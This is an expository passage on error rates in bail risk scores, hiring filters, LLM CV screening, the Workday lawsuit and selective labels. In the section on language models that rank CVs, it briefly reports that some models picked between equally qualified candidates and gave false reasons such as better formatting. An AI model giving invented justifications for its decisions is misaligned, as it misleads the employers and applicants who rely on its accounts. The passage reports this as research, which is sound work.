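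When ProPublica counted only high scores in Broward County as flags, the false positive rate fell from 45% to 16% for Black defendants and from 23% to 5% for white defendants. That would cut wrongful flags from 805 to about 290 among Black defendants and from 349 to about 75 among white defendants. As with face matching, the gap between the two groups' rates shrank, from 21 percentage points to 11, but the rate for Black defendants went from about two times the rate for white defendants to about three times.

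Some recent proposals are compromises between one threshold and equal error rates. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) keeps one threshold for all groups, to comply with anti-discrimination law, and chooses it by weighing missed cases, the number of interventions and differences in recall between groups. A court would have to choose the weights carefully, because it could shrink the differences in recall by flagging almost everyone. Wu and colleagues propose minimising the weighted cost of errors while keeping differences in false negative rates within a small tolerance. In bail decisions, it would make more sense to apply the tolerance to false positive rates, because those measure the risk that harmless defendants are flagged.

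### Error rates depend on who is in the group

A false positive rate can change even when the court treats every defendant exactly as before. If police in Broward County had arrested another 1,640 Black people for trivial offences, all with low scores and no later arrests, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants. The court would still have wrongly flagged the same 805 people.

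Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that even groups with the same average risk can have different error rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a 30% risk, while in another group half have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, so the average is 30% in both. With a threshold of 40%, the court detains nobody in the first group. It detains half of the second group, where the false positive rate is 36%. A difference in false positive rates therefore doesn't prove that a court uses different standards for different groups.

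Chouldechova notes that groups with equal error rates overall may still have unequal rates among defendants with similar records. Equal rates are also harder to achieve with more subgroups, and Wu and colleagues point out that combinations of race, sex, religion and education quickly run into the hundreds.

These objections are good reasons not to make equal error rates an absolute rule. But a court can still treat a large gap between groups as a possible sign that the score leaves out relevant information, that the threshold is too low, or that police practices bring different kinds of people before the judge.

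### Mayson's critique

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson makes the more basic objection that equal error rates require a court to treat people alike if their outcomes will be the same, though at the hearing it can know only their risk. Two defendants with a 20% risk look the same to the judge, even if one will later reoffend and the other will not. Mayson calls it "nonsensical" to base a prediction on outcomes that nobody knows yet.

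This is a strong argument against telling a judge to treat two equally risky defendants differently, but a weaker one against using error rates to evaluate a policy. Jurors don't know which defendants are innocent either, but a legislature can reasonably ask how often a standard of proof convicts innocent people and who those people tend to be.

Mayson also doubts that equal error rates would help Black communities overall. If an algorithm misses half of the reoffenders in each group, it misses more reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, and their victims may live in the same neighbourhoods. In the two-group example, raising only group A's threshold prevents 200 wrongful detentions in that group but adds 200 misses. Whether the group gains depends on how its members would weigh those harms and how many of the victims belong to it.

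Mayson also does not think courts should go back to relying on judges' intuition. Judges consider many of the same facts as the algorithms, such as criminal history, and may add their own biases. Mayson cites two studies that argued racial disparities came from how people responded to risk scores, not from the scores themselves. An algorithm's errors are easier to count than a judge's.

She proposes that courts respond to high risk with support wherever possible, instead of detention. This would make a wrongful flag much less harmful and a lower threshold easier to justify. Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly suggest that risky defendants could be supervised in the community. Supervision can still be a burden, so how much this helps depends on what the court requires of people.

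### When an arrest stands in for a crime

Researchers tested COMPAS against new arrests because nobody has a full record of crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, a Black defendant with the same risk of arrest as a white defendant has a lower risk of committing a crime.

Suppose police arrest 60% of the Black defendants who commit a new offence and 40% of the white defendants who do. A 30% risk of arrest then corresponds to a 50% risk of offending for a Black defendant and a 75% risk for a white one. A single threshold based on arrests would be much stricter for Black defendants. Equal false positive rates would not fix this, because offenders whom the police never caught would count as harmless.

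The distortion is probably smaller for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matched the mix that victims reported. This supports their choice to predict violent arrests instead of arrests of any kind. Mayson replies that victims' reports may be skewed too, for example if white communities report domestic violence less often.

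Adjusting the thresholds to cancel out the bias would require knowing how large it is, and usually nobody does. Mayson proposes that courts stop predicting arrests for minor offenses and predict serious crime only where the data are good enough. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Where predictions are not accurate enough to use, a court has no sound basis for either a single threshold or separate ones.

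Detention creates a further gap in the data, since nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

### What the state owes each defendant

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about how Black defendants fared compared with white ones. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would have been just without the racial disparity. Even if error rates were equal, detention based on risk would still lock people up for what they might do, and defendants might still have no good way to understand or challenge their scores.

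A risk score's precision can be similar across groups but low in all of them. In ProPublica's data, 1,986 defendants had a medium or high COMPAS score for violence, and 389 of them were arrested for a new violent offence within two years. Precision was about 20%, with little difference between Black defendants (21%) and white defendants (17%). Detaining all 1,986 would have meant wrongly detaining about four people for each one who was later arrested for violence.

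Under the cost rule, that would be worthwhile only if missing a violent offender were more than four times as bad as wrongly detaining someone. Blackstone's maxim treats harming the innocent as the worse error. Detention before trial may deserve a lower standard than conviction because it is meant to be temporary, but its short duration also limits its benefits. The score covers two years, while detaining someone for three months can prevent only the crimes they would have committed in those months.

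The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* treats differences in error rates as a useful diagnostic for the whole system, not as a constraint that an algorithm must satisfy. That seems right for bail. A court should first decide how much risk justifies detaining someone, and apply that standard to everyone. If the resulting error rates are very unequal, the court should look for the cause and consider whether the threshold is too low or whether something less harmful than jail would be enough.

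### The current standing of risk tools

Courts and campaigners still disagree about these tools. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed risk assessments at sentencing in 2016. In 2018, more than 100 civil rights organisations urged courts not to use them in pretrial decisions, according to Mayson.

Researchers are still testing risk scores in working courts. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for release and bail decisions. The trial randomly assigned the tool's recommendations among arrested people, who did not know which group they were in. An earlier trial in Wisconsin studied a related question. Unlike comparisons of scores with later arrests, such trials can show how a recommendation changes judges' decisions.

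The Utah researchers count a defendant as "released" if the judge doesn't require cash bail, even though the defendant may remain in jail for another reason. They also want to improve the tool by considering what would happen under each decision the judge could make. Doing so would come closer to what the cost rule requires than predicting risk alone. For example, a defendant who is likely to miss a court date but would turn up after a reminder has a high risk score, even though there is little reason to jail them.

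## Qualified applicants rejected by hiring filters

An employer with more qualified applicants than jobs has to reject some of them, however good its filter is. A better filter can reduce only the number rejected by mistake. A judge, by contrast, can release every defendant whose risk is low enough.

### Rejection by scarcity and rejection by error

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 500 of the applicants are qualified, meaning they would succeed in the job. The employer hires 100 people, and 80 of them succeed. The employer counts a good hire as the positive, so it would call this a precision of 80%. The table also gives the measures from the rejected applicants' side, and compares the employer's filter with a lottery and with a filter that never hires an unqualified person.

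| | Lottery | Employer's filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires who succeed | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 450 | 420 | 400 |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected (false positive rate) | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Share of rejected applicants who were unqualified (precision) | 50% | 53% | 56% |

Compared with a lottery, a perfect filter would double the success rate among hires but reduce the number of qualified people rejected by only a ninth, from 450 to 400. The employer rejects 420 qualified people, 400 because there are too few jobs and 20 because its filter makes mistakes.

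Those 20 match the 20 unsuitable hires, each of whom took a place that a qualified applicant could have had. The two numbers are always equal if the employer fills every place and has at least as many qualified applicants as places. An employer that makes fewer bad hires therefore rejects fewer qualified people. Lu and Smits's proof for a fixed number of places also means that a less noisy assessment can't increase mistaken rejections.

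Nobody can tell which 20 of the 420 were rejected because of the filter's errors, since even a perfect filter would have had to reject 400 of the 500 good applicants. If a perfect filter chose among the 500 at random, each would have a 20% chance of a job. With the employer's filter, their average chance is 16%. That loss is small for each applicant if it is spread evenly, and an applicant who loses a fair contest for a scarce job hasn't been wronged.

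In practice, errors are rarely spread evenly among qualified applicants. Suppose 80 of the 500 qualified applicants have a gap in their work history, and the filter rejects everyone with a gap. Those 80 have no chance of a job, while the other 420 each have a 19% chance. The employer still makes 80 good hires and doesn't notice a problem. A rejection plausibly wrongs a qualified applicant if the employer relied on something false or barely relevant to the work, and could reasonably have avoided doing so.

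### The Taylor-Russell tables

In 1939 Taylor and Russell published tables that predict the success rate among hires from three numbers. *Validity* is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance, where 0 means that the score is useless and 1 that it is perfect. The *selection ratio* is the share of applicants hired. The *base rate* in these tables is the share of applicants who are qualified, whereas elsewhere in this discussion it is the share of people the screen is looking for. The model assumes that scores and performance both follow bell curves, and calculates:

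success rate = P(score above the cut-off and performance above the standard) / P(score above the cut-off)

*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the documentation for a statistics package, gives several worked examples. The table shows three of them scaled to 1,000 applicants, along with the example above, which requires a validity of about 0.44.

| Qualified | Hired | Validity | Success rate among hires | Qualified people rejected | Because of scarcity | Because of error |
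|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 0.35 | 70% | 361 | 300 | 61 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.44 | 80% | 420 | 400 | 20 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.44 | 65% | about 180 | 0 | about 180 |
| 600 | 200 | two tests, 0.70 each | 97% | 406 | 400 | 6 |
| 600 | 500 | two tests, 0.70 each | 87% | 167 | 100 | 67 |

The second and third rows use the same filter, but 80% of hires succeed with 100 places and only 65% with 500. An employer can therefore raise its success rate by attracting more applicants for the same jobs, without judging them any better. Rejections by error also rise from 20 with 100 places to about 180 with 500, because none of the rejections are then due to scarcity. A qualified applicant has more reason to complain about a mediocre filter when there are plenty of jobs.

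The tables need a figure for validity, which is hard to measure because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to care more about their hires than about the people they reject. A bad hire wastes wages, training and the time of whoever has to manage and then replace that person, and may harm colleagues or customers. Rejecting a good applicant does the employer almost no harm if another is available. The employer in the example turned away 420 qualified people and still filled every place. Employers have more reason to avoid mistaken rejections when qualified applicants are scarce, because each one may leave a job empty.

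Employers also receive more applications than they can read. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 156 employers that used the same screening company and found an average of 2,404 applications per position. Spending five minutes on each would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. According to people suing Workday, cited in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million job offers. That is about 13 applications per offer.

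An employer with 2,404 applications and time to read 100 needs some way to choose which ones to read, but that need doesn't justify any particular filter. A crude rule has to be compared with a better filter and with a lottery, which would at least give every qualified applicant a chance.

### Knockout rules and keyword filters

A knockout rule rejects everyone who fails a single condition. Some of these rules, such as requiring a nurse to hold a nursing licence, wrongly reject few people. Others, such as rejecting anyone who has been out of work for six months, use a fact that only loosely predicts how well someone would do the job. *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that 88% of the employers surveyed agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified high-skilled candidates who did not match the exact criteria in the job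 description. That figure measures employers' opinions, not how many people they wrongly rejected.

Several lenient rules can together reject many qualified applicants. If a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent rules, the chance of passing all five is only 59%. The chance is higher if the same people tend to fail several rules. In an example from the Taylor-Russell documentation, half of all applicants pass each of two moderately correlated tests, but 30% of all applicants and 42% of qualified applicants pass both.

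Keyword filters reject CVs that don't contain enough of the words in the job description. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (Fofanah, 2026) compared a keyword filter with one that matches CVs to jobs by meaning, so that "statistical analysis" can count as "data modeling". On 1,000 artificial pairs of CVs and jobs, the keyword filter rejected 55% of the qualified candidates and the other filter rejected 8%. Of the candidates they accepted, 62% were qualified with the keyword filter and 89% with the other.

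The simulation shows how a keyword filter can fail, but it doesn't measure how often real ones do. Fofanah built the data by varying the wording of CVs while keeping the skills the same, so the keyword filter was bound to do badly. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026), an earlier paper on the same idea, acknowledges that the direction of such a result is expected. Fofanah also aimed for similar acceptance rates from the two filters, but the published figures imply that the one matching by meaning accepted about 40% more candidates. Part of its advantage therefore came from accepting more candidates, though that alone would not explain why its choices were also more accurate.

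### Criminal-record checks that name the wrong person

A criminal-record check can lead an employer to reject an applicant because of another person's crime. Companies that sell these checks search court records, and a search by name can return a stranger's conviction.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants have a conviction that rules them out. A name search finds all 10, but also attaches a stranger's record to 2% of the other 990, or about 20 people. Two-thirds of the applicants it flags are innocent of the crime on their report. If the search also required a matching date of birth, and this cut the false matches from 20 to one, precision would rise from 33% to 91%. The stricter search might miss a few real convictions because of mistyped dates.

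Background checks can also contain errors when they identify the right person. Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, compared private background checks on 101 people with official state records. At least half had a false positive on their report, and about nine in ten had something missing. The sample is small, and the study can't show how often people with no record are given a stranger's record.

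In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile background reports to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". An employer must give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. This is a better safeguard than asking an operator to compare two faces, because applicants usually know whether they have been convicted. But the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the employer may fill the job in the meantime.

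### Language models that rank CVs

Many employers now use general-purpose language models to read CVs. To measure how often a model picks the wrong person, researchers need to know which candidate is better qualified. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore constructed CVs from 186 real job advertisements. They generated CVs that met the stated requirements, then added one to three preferred qualifications or removed one to three required ones. In each unequal pair, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and at least one more. The researchers asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

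| Model | Better candidate chosen, one qualification apart | Better candidate chosen, three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges reflect the two models that wrote the CVs. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, and an employer that passes these cases to a recruiter loses some time but wrongs nobody. GPT-5 picked the weaker candidate in about 10% of its errors, which would be about 1% of the pairs that differed by one qualification. If the employer forced the model to choose and it guessed when undecided, it would pick the weaker candidate in about 7% of these pairs.

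Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers used real CVs from an online forum. Larger and newer models generally did better, so models released since then probably make fewer of these errors. Still, real applicants seldom differ so neatly. When one has more experience and the other has better training, no test can establish for certain which choice is right.

The models also had to judge equally qualified candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race and gender. The right response was to decline to choose, but most models picked someone in more than 10% of these pairs. Some gave false reasons for the choice, such as better formatting.

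#### What changes when only the name changes

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one.

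GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women.

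The average gap understates how much names matter, because decisions in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs, although its average gap was only 3 points. The applicants in each pair were equally qualified, so when the answers differed, one must have been wrong. At least 7.6% of Llama's decisions were therefore mistakes.

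Results also depend on the model's task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions with different signs of gender and ethnicity. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The study also cites an experiment in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

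An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of a different model, or of the same model doing a different task. The employer also needs to test for more than bias, because a model that picked applicants at random would show no average gap between groups but would still reject many qualified people.

### When many employers use the same filter

As with integrity tests, an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may fail elsewhere for the same reason. Suppose a group of qualified applicants all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers' decisions are independent, all ten employers reject only about 0.1% of the applicants (0.5^10). If they all use one filter that always gives the same answer for the same applicant, all ten reject 50%.

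Bommasani and colleagues tested this on about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics, a screening company, assessed between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

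Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each application had independently carried the average risk of rejection, the figure would have been about 1 in 6,000. This comparison is crude because some jobs were harder to get than others, but the researchers also found that more people were rejected for every position than would be expected by chance. They estimated that applicants who applied more widely would need 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

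This is partly because 42 of the models served more than one company. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could affect applications for most of a year.

The data don't show how many of these rejections were mistakes. Some people may have been unsuited to all ten jobs, in which case different filters would also have rejected them. The researchers point out that rejections in the earlier field experiment looked independent, but its applicants were fictitious and probably more alike than real ones. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model, so nobody was shut out completely.

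#### Whether a shared filter leaves more people without work

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether employers use one filter or many. If employers rank applicants identically and hire one after another, the runner-up for the first job gets the second job.

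The ten-employer example has a different result because it assumes employers stick to a fixed standard. With the shared filter, half of the qualified applicants pass all ten screens, but each can accept only one job. Employers left with vacancies would have to reconsider people they had rejected or leave the jobs empty.

According to Hedden and Raghavan, the philosopher Kathleen Creel objects to exclusion itself. Creel draws on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that applicants whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject a shared filter if employers could easily adopt an alternative that reduces this kind of exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Creel's preferred alternative is adding some randomness to employers' decisions. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered by a human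 is worth little to an applicant who still doesn't get a job.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing for a single round of hiring but weaker over several years, because a shared filter may leave the same people without work every time, whereas different filters would spread the exclusion around. One person going a year without work is probably worse than twelve people each going a month without it. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that several different filters can draw on more information than one, although a single filter that combined them could do as well. They note that discrimination may be easier to detect when all employers use the same filter.

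### The four-fifths rule

US regulators test hiring procedures for discrimination by comparing *selection rates*, the share of each group's applicants who pass. Under the four-fifths rule, a procedure may warrant investigation if one group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

A hiring filter can satisfy the four-fifths rule across all jobs combined but fail it for individual jobs. Across all pymetrics applications, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants got a recommendation, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the rule. But US guidelines apply the rule job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues found that 136 of the 772 positions with enough data (17.6%) failed it for Black applicants, or 10.6% after correcting for multiple tests. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed. Only 40%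 of applicants had stated their race, so the true figures may differ.

Because the rule uses selection rates, it can miss large differences in rejection rates. An employer that accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another has a selection-rate ratio of 0.84 and satisfies the rule, though it rejects the second group four times as often. An employer that accepts 5% and 3% has a ratio of 0.60 and fails if the difference is significant, even though its rejection rates are 95% and 97%.

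The selection rate also counts all applicants, qualified or not. A filter that rejected 90% of the qualified applicants in every group could still satisfy the rule. The rule is useful for flagging possible discrimination, but it doesn't limit how many qualified applicants an employer may reject by mistake.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched American lawsuit over automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023 after employers that used its tools rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within hours of his application. Mobley and the other plaintiffs say Workday's software disproportionately harms Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications.

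A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of a faulty hiring filter than they seem. At the average rate of about 13 applications per offer, someone who sent 100 applications would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers, if the outcomes were independent. Among a million such applicants, chance alone would leave nearly 400 without an offer. A rejection within hours suggests that no person read the application, but it could come from a simple knockout rule set by the employer.

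The court has let much of the case proceed. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar" for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says courts look more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence. In summer 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, let the claims under California law continue and refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked to turn the other claims into class actions.

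Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday says its customers decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not.

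That last comparison proves little either way, because most applications fail wherever people send them. It would be better to test whether similar applicants failed more often at the 112 employers than elsewhere. Who decides depends on what recruiters do with the software's output. One of the disputed features labels applicants' skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for the job, according to the court's 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday*. A "low" label is only advice if recruiters read every application, but it is in effect a rejection if they never open the applications that receive it.

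Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated, and Workday's November filings give no count of the applicants rejected because of it.

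## Errors that leave no record

An employer finds out about its bad hires, but it can't count the good applicants it rejected by mistake, because it never finds out how they would have done the job. Courts have the same problem with defendants awaiting trial. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the police may well record it, but detaining someone who would not have committed one leaves no such record.

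### What each institution can observe

| Institution | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Misses | Rightly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail court | Not seen | Not seen | Seen | Seen |
| Employer | Not seen | Not seen | Seen | Seen |
| Police making stops | Seen | Seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Criminal court | Rarely certain | Sometimes discovered later | Rarely discovered | Rarely certain |

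Even "seen" is generous, since some released defendants commit crimes that the police never solve.

To calculate recall, an institution needs to count the people it rightly flagged and the people it missed. To calculate the false positive rate, it needs to count the people it wrongly flagged and those it rightly left alone. Bail courts and employers see outcomes only for people they did not flag, and police see them only for people they stopped, so none of them can calculate either measure from their own records. Police can calculate precision, which concerns only flagged people, but bail courts and employers can't.

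Missing outcomes can leave precision, recall and the false positive rate almost completely undetermined. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examined bail hearings in New York City, where judges must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released 736, and 113 of those failed to appear. Nobody knows how many of the other 264 would have failed to appear if released. If all of them would have, the judges' decisions to detain had a precision of 100%, a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of zero. If none would have, precision and recall were zero and the false positive rate was 30%.

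Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A label is the recorded outcome against which they test a prediction. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers described a similar problem, verification bias, in 1983. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that banks also face selective labels, because they never learn whether the people they refused loans would have repaid.

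Testing a risk score such as COMPAS only on people who were free to offend can make it look more accurate than it is. If most detained defendants would not have offended if released, a score that rates them as dangerous is wrong about most of them, but none of those errors appear in the test. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that such testing could undermine the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems be appropriately accurate, since the required documentation may leave out the cases that matter most.

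### Whether hidden errors lead to too many flags

A judge may face public anger for releasing someone who later commits murder, but hears nothing more after detaining a harmless person. This gives a cautious judge a reason to detain too many people. Suppose a wrongful detention is 4 times as bad as a miss, so a judge should detain only people whose risk is above 80%. A judge who feels only a tenth of the harm of wrongful detentions will act as if the ratio were 0.4, and detain anyone with a risk above 29% (0.4 / 1.4).

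Employers and lenders have a similar incentive. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes a model for settings such as lending and hiring in which the decision-maker loses nothing by rejecting someone, qualified or not.

Some evidence suggests that judges respond to such pressures. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because following it gives some protection from blame. The same mechanism could also discourage leniency. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a decision-maker who is reluctant to depart from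 a recommendation, as a judge might be to overrule a high-risk assessment.

More direct evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The less accurate judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They could learn almost nothing from the earlier case about the defendants in front of them, and the extra detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct rates.

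But judges in the same city overrode the algorithm to detain people only slightly more often than to release them. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, harsher overrides made up about 10% of all cases and more lenient ones about 9%.

Recording errors isn't enough to prevent over-flagging. New York's police recorded their fruitless stops but kept making them, even though about 97% of the stops for suspected weapons found none. Officers had the information but suffered little of the harm. Hidden errors remove one check on over-flagging, but whether a court detains too many people still depends on how the harm of detaining someone unnecessarily compares with the harm of releasing someone who should have been detained.

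### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In many courts, the judge who hears a case is whoever is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can compare these judges' results to learn what some of the detained defendants would have done if released.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 126 fail to appear, and the strict one releases 800, of whom 96 fail to appear. If the strict judge detained everyone the lenient judge would have detained, plus another 100, then 30 of those 100 would have failed to appear, and the strict judge wrongly flagged the other 70.

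This calculation assumes that strict judges differ from others only in setting a lower threshold for detention. They may also be more or less accurate than other judges. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of three judges deciding whether people were negligent. In every 1,000 cases, one judge finds 590 people liable, 20 of them wrongly, and another finds 510 liable, 180 of them wrongly. The first judge finds more people liable but makes fewer wrongful findings, so the difference of 80 doesn't represent a group of borderline cases. A researcher who assumed it did could draw the wrong conclusion about the effects of being found liable.

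### Predicting who will miss court in New York

Kleinberg and Lakkaraju's team used this natural experiment to ask whether an algorithm could choose whom to detain better than judges do. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants, using the current charge, prior record and age, but not race. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The team then tested it on cases not used in training.

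Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, so the model correctly rated them as very risky. This alone doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because a judge might accept a high risk to avoid jailing people.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9% of defendants, with the next fifth, whose detention rate was 6.6 percentage points higher. Only a third of the extra detentions came from the riskiest 12% of defendants. All of them would have if the stricter judges had ranked defendants as the model did and simply lowered their threshold for detention. The stricter judges reduced failures to appear by 9.9%, but detaining the same number of people in the model's order would have reduced them by 20.1%.

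This comparison is convincing because the additional people the model would detain had all been released by lenient judges, so their outcomes were known. The researchers also looked for signs that the lenient judges were especially good at spotting risks the model could not detect, and found none.

#### Replacing the judges' ranking

In a larger simulation, the model decided every case. It would release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers used released defendants with similar records to estimate what those people would have done. In the version published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues report up to 24.7% fewer failures to appear, which they call "crime", with the same share of defendants in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more failures to appear. The 24.7% reduction came with 11.1% fewer re-arrests and 15% fewer re-arrests for violent crimes.

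The table applies the working paper's figures to 1,000 defendants. The last row follows by arithmetic, because the number of people who would fail to appear if released is fixed.

| | Judges | Model, same number jailed | Model, same number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 264 | 264 | 154 |
| Released and failed to appear (misses) | 113 | 85 | 113 |
| Wrongful detentions, compared with judges | – | 28 fewer | 110 fewer |

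At the same jailing rate, the model detains 28 more people who would have failed to appear, and therefore 28 fewer who would have appeared. If the number of misses is kept the same instead, 110 fewer people are jailed, all of whom had been wrongly detained. A court could also reduce both kinds of error by jailing some number of people between 154 and 264.

The trade-off between wrongful detentions and misses holds only for a given way of ranking defendants. A better ranking could reduce both, but the court would still have to decide how bad a wrongful detention is relative to a miss in order to set the threshold.

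#### How far to trust the simulation

The risk estimate for detained defendants is the least reliable part. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the data don't include, and never release a young defendant who has one. Suppose also that of 100 young defendants, 60 have no tattoo and a 10% risk, while 40 have a tattoo and a 60% risk. An estimate based on the records of released defendants would then put the average risk for all 100 at 10%, when it is actually 30%.

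The researchers tested how much this could matter by assuming the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges would detain would have failed to appear. The model still achieved 58.3% of the estimated reduction in crime (about 14% less crime) or 44.2% of the estimated reduction in jailing (about 19% fewer people in jail). At a fixed jailing rate, most of the gain came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, which can be estimated without guessing what detained defendants would have done.

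The simulation also assumes that judges would always follow the model. In its main version, Black and Hispanic people made up almost the same share of those in jail as under the judges (90.1%, against 88.9%), though other versions could reduce racial disparities and still produce gains. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where "crime" included re-arrest, the gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

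Rambachan (2022) objects in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that the comparison treats judges as having the same priorities and the same private information. He analysed New York judges one by one and allowed their priorities to differ. Under these weaker assumptions, at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. Replacing those judges' decisions with the model's only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk did at least as well as the existing system. Replacing them for every defendant could do better or worse, depending on how heavily society weighs detention against missed court dates. These results support using the model for the clearest cases more than replacing judges.

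### Judges who override a risk score

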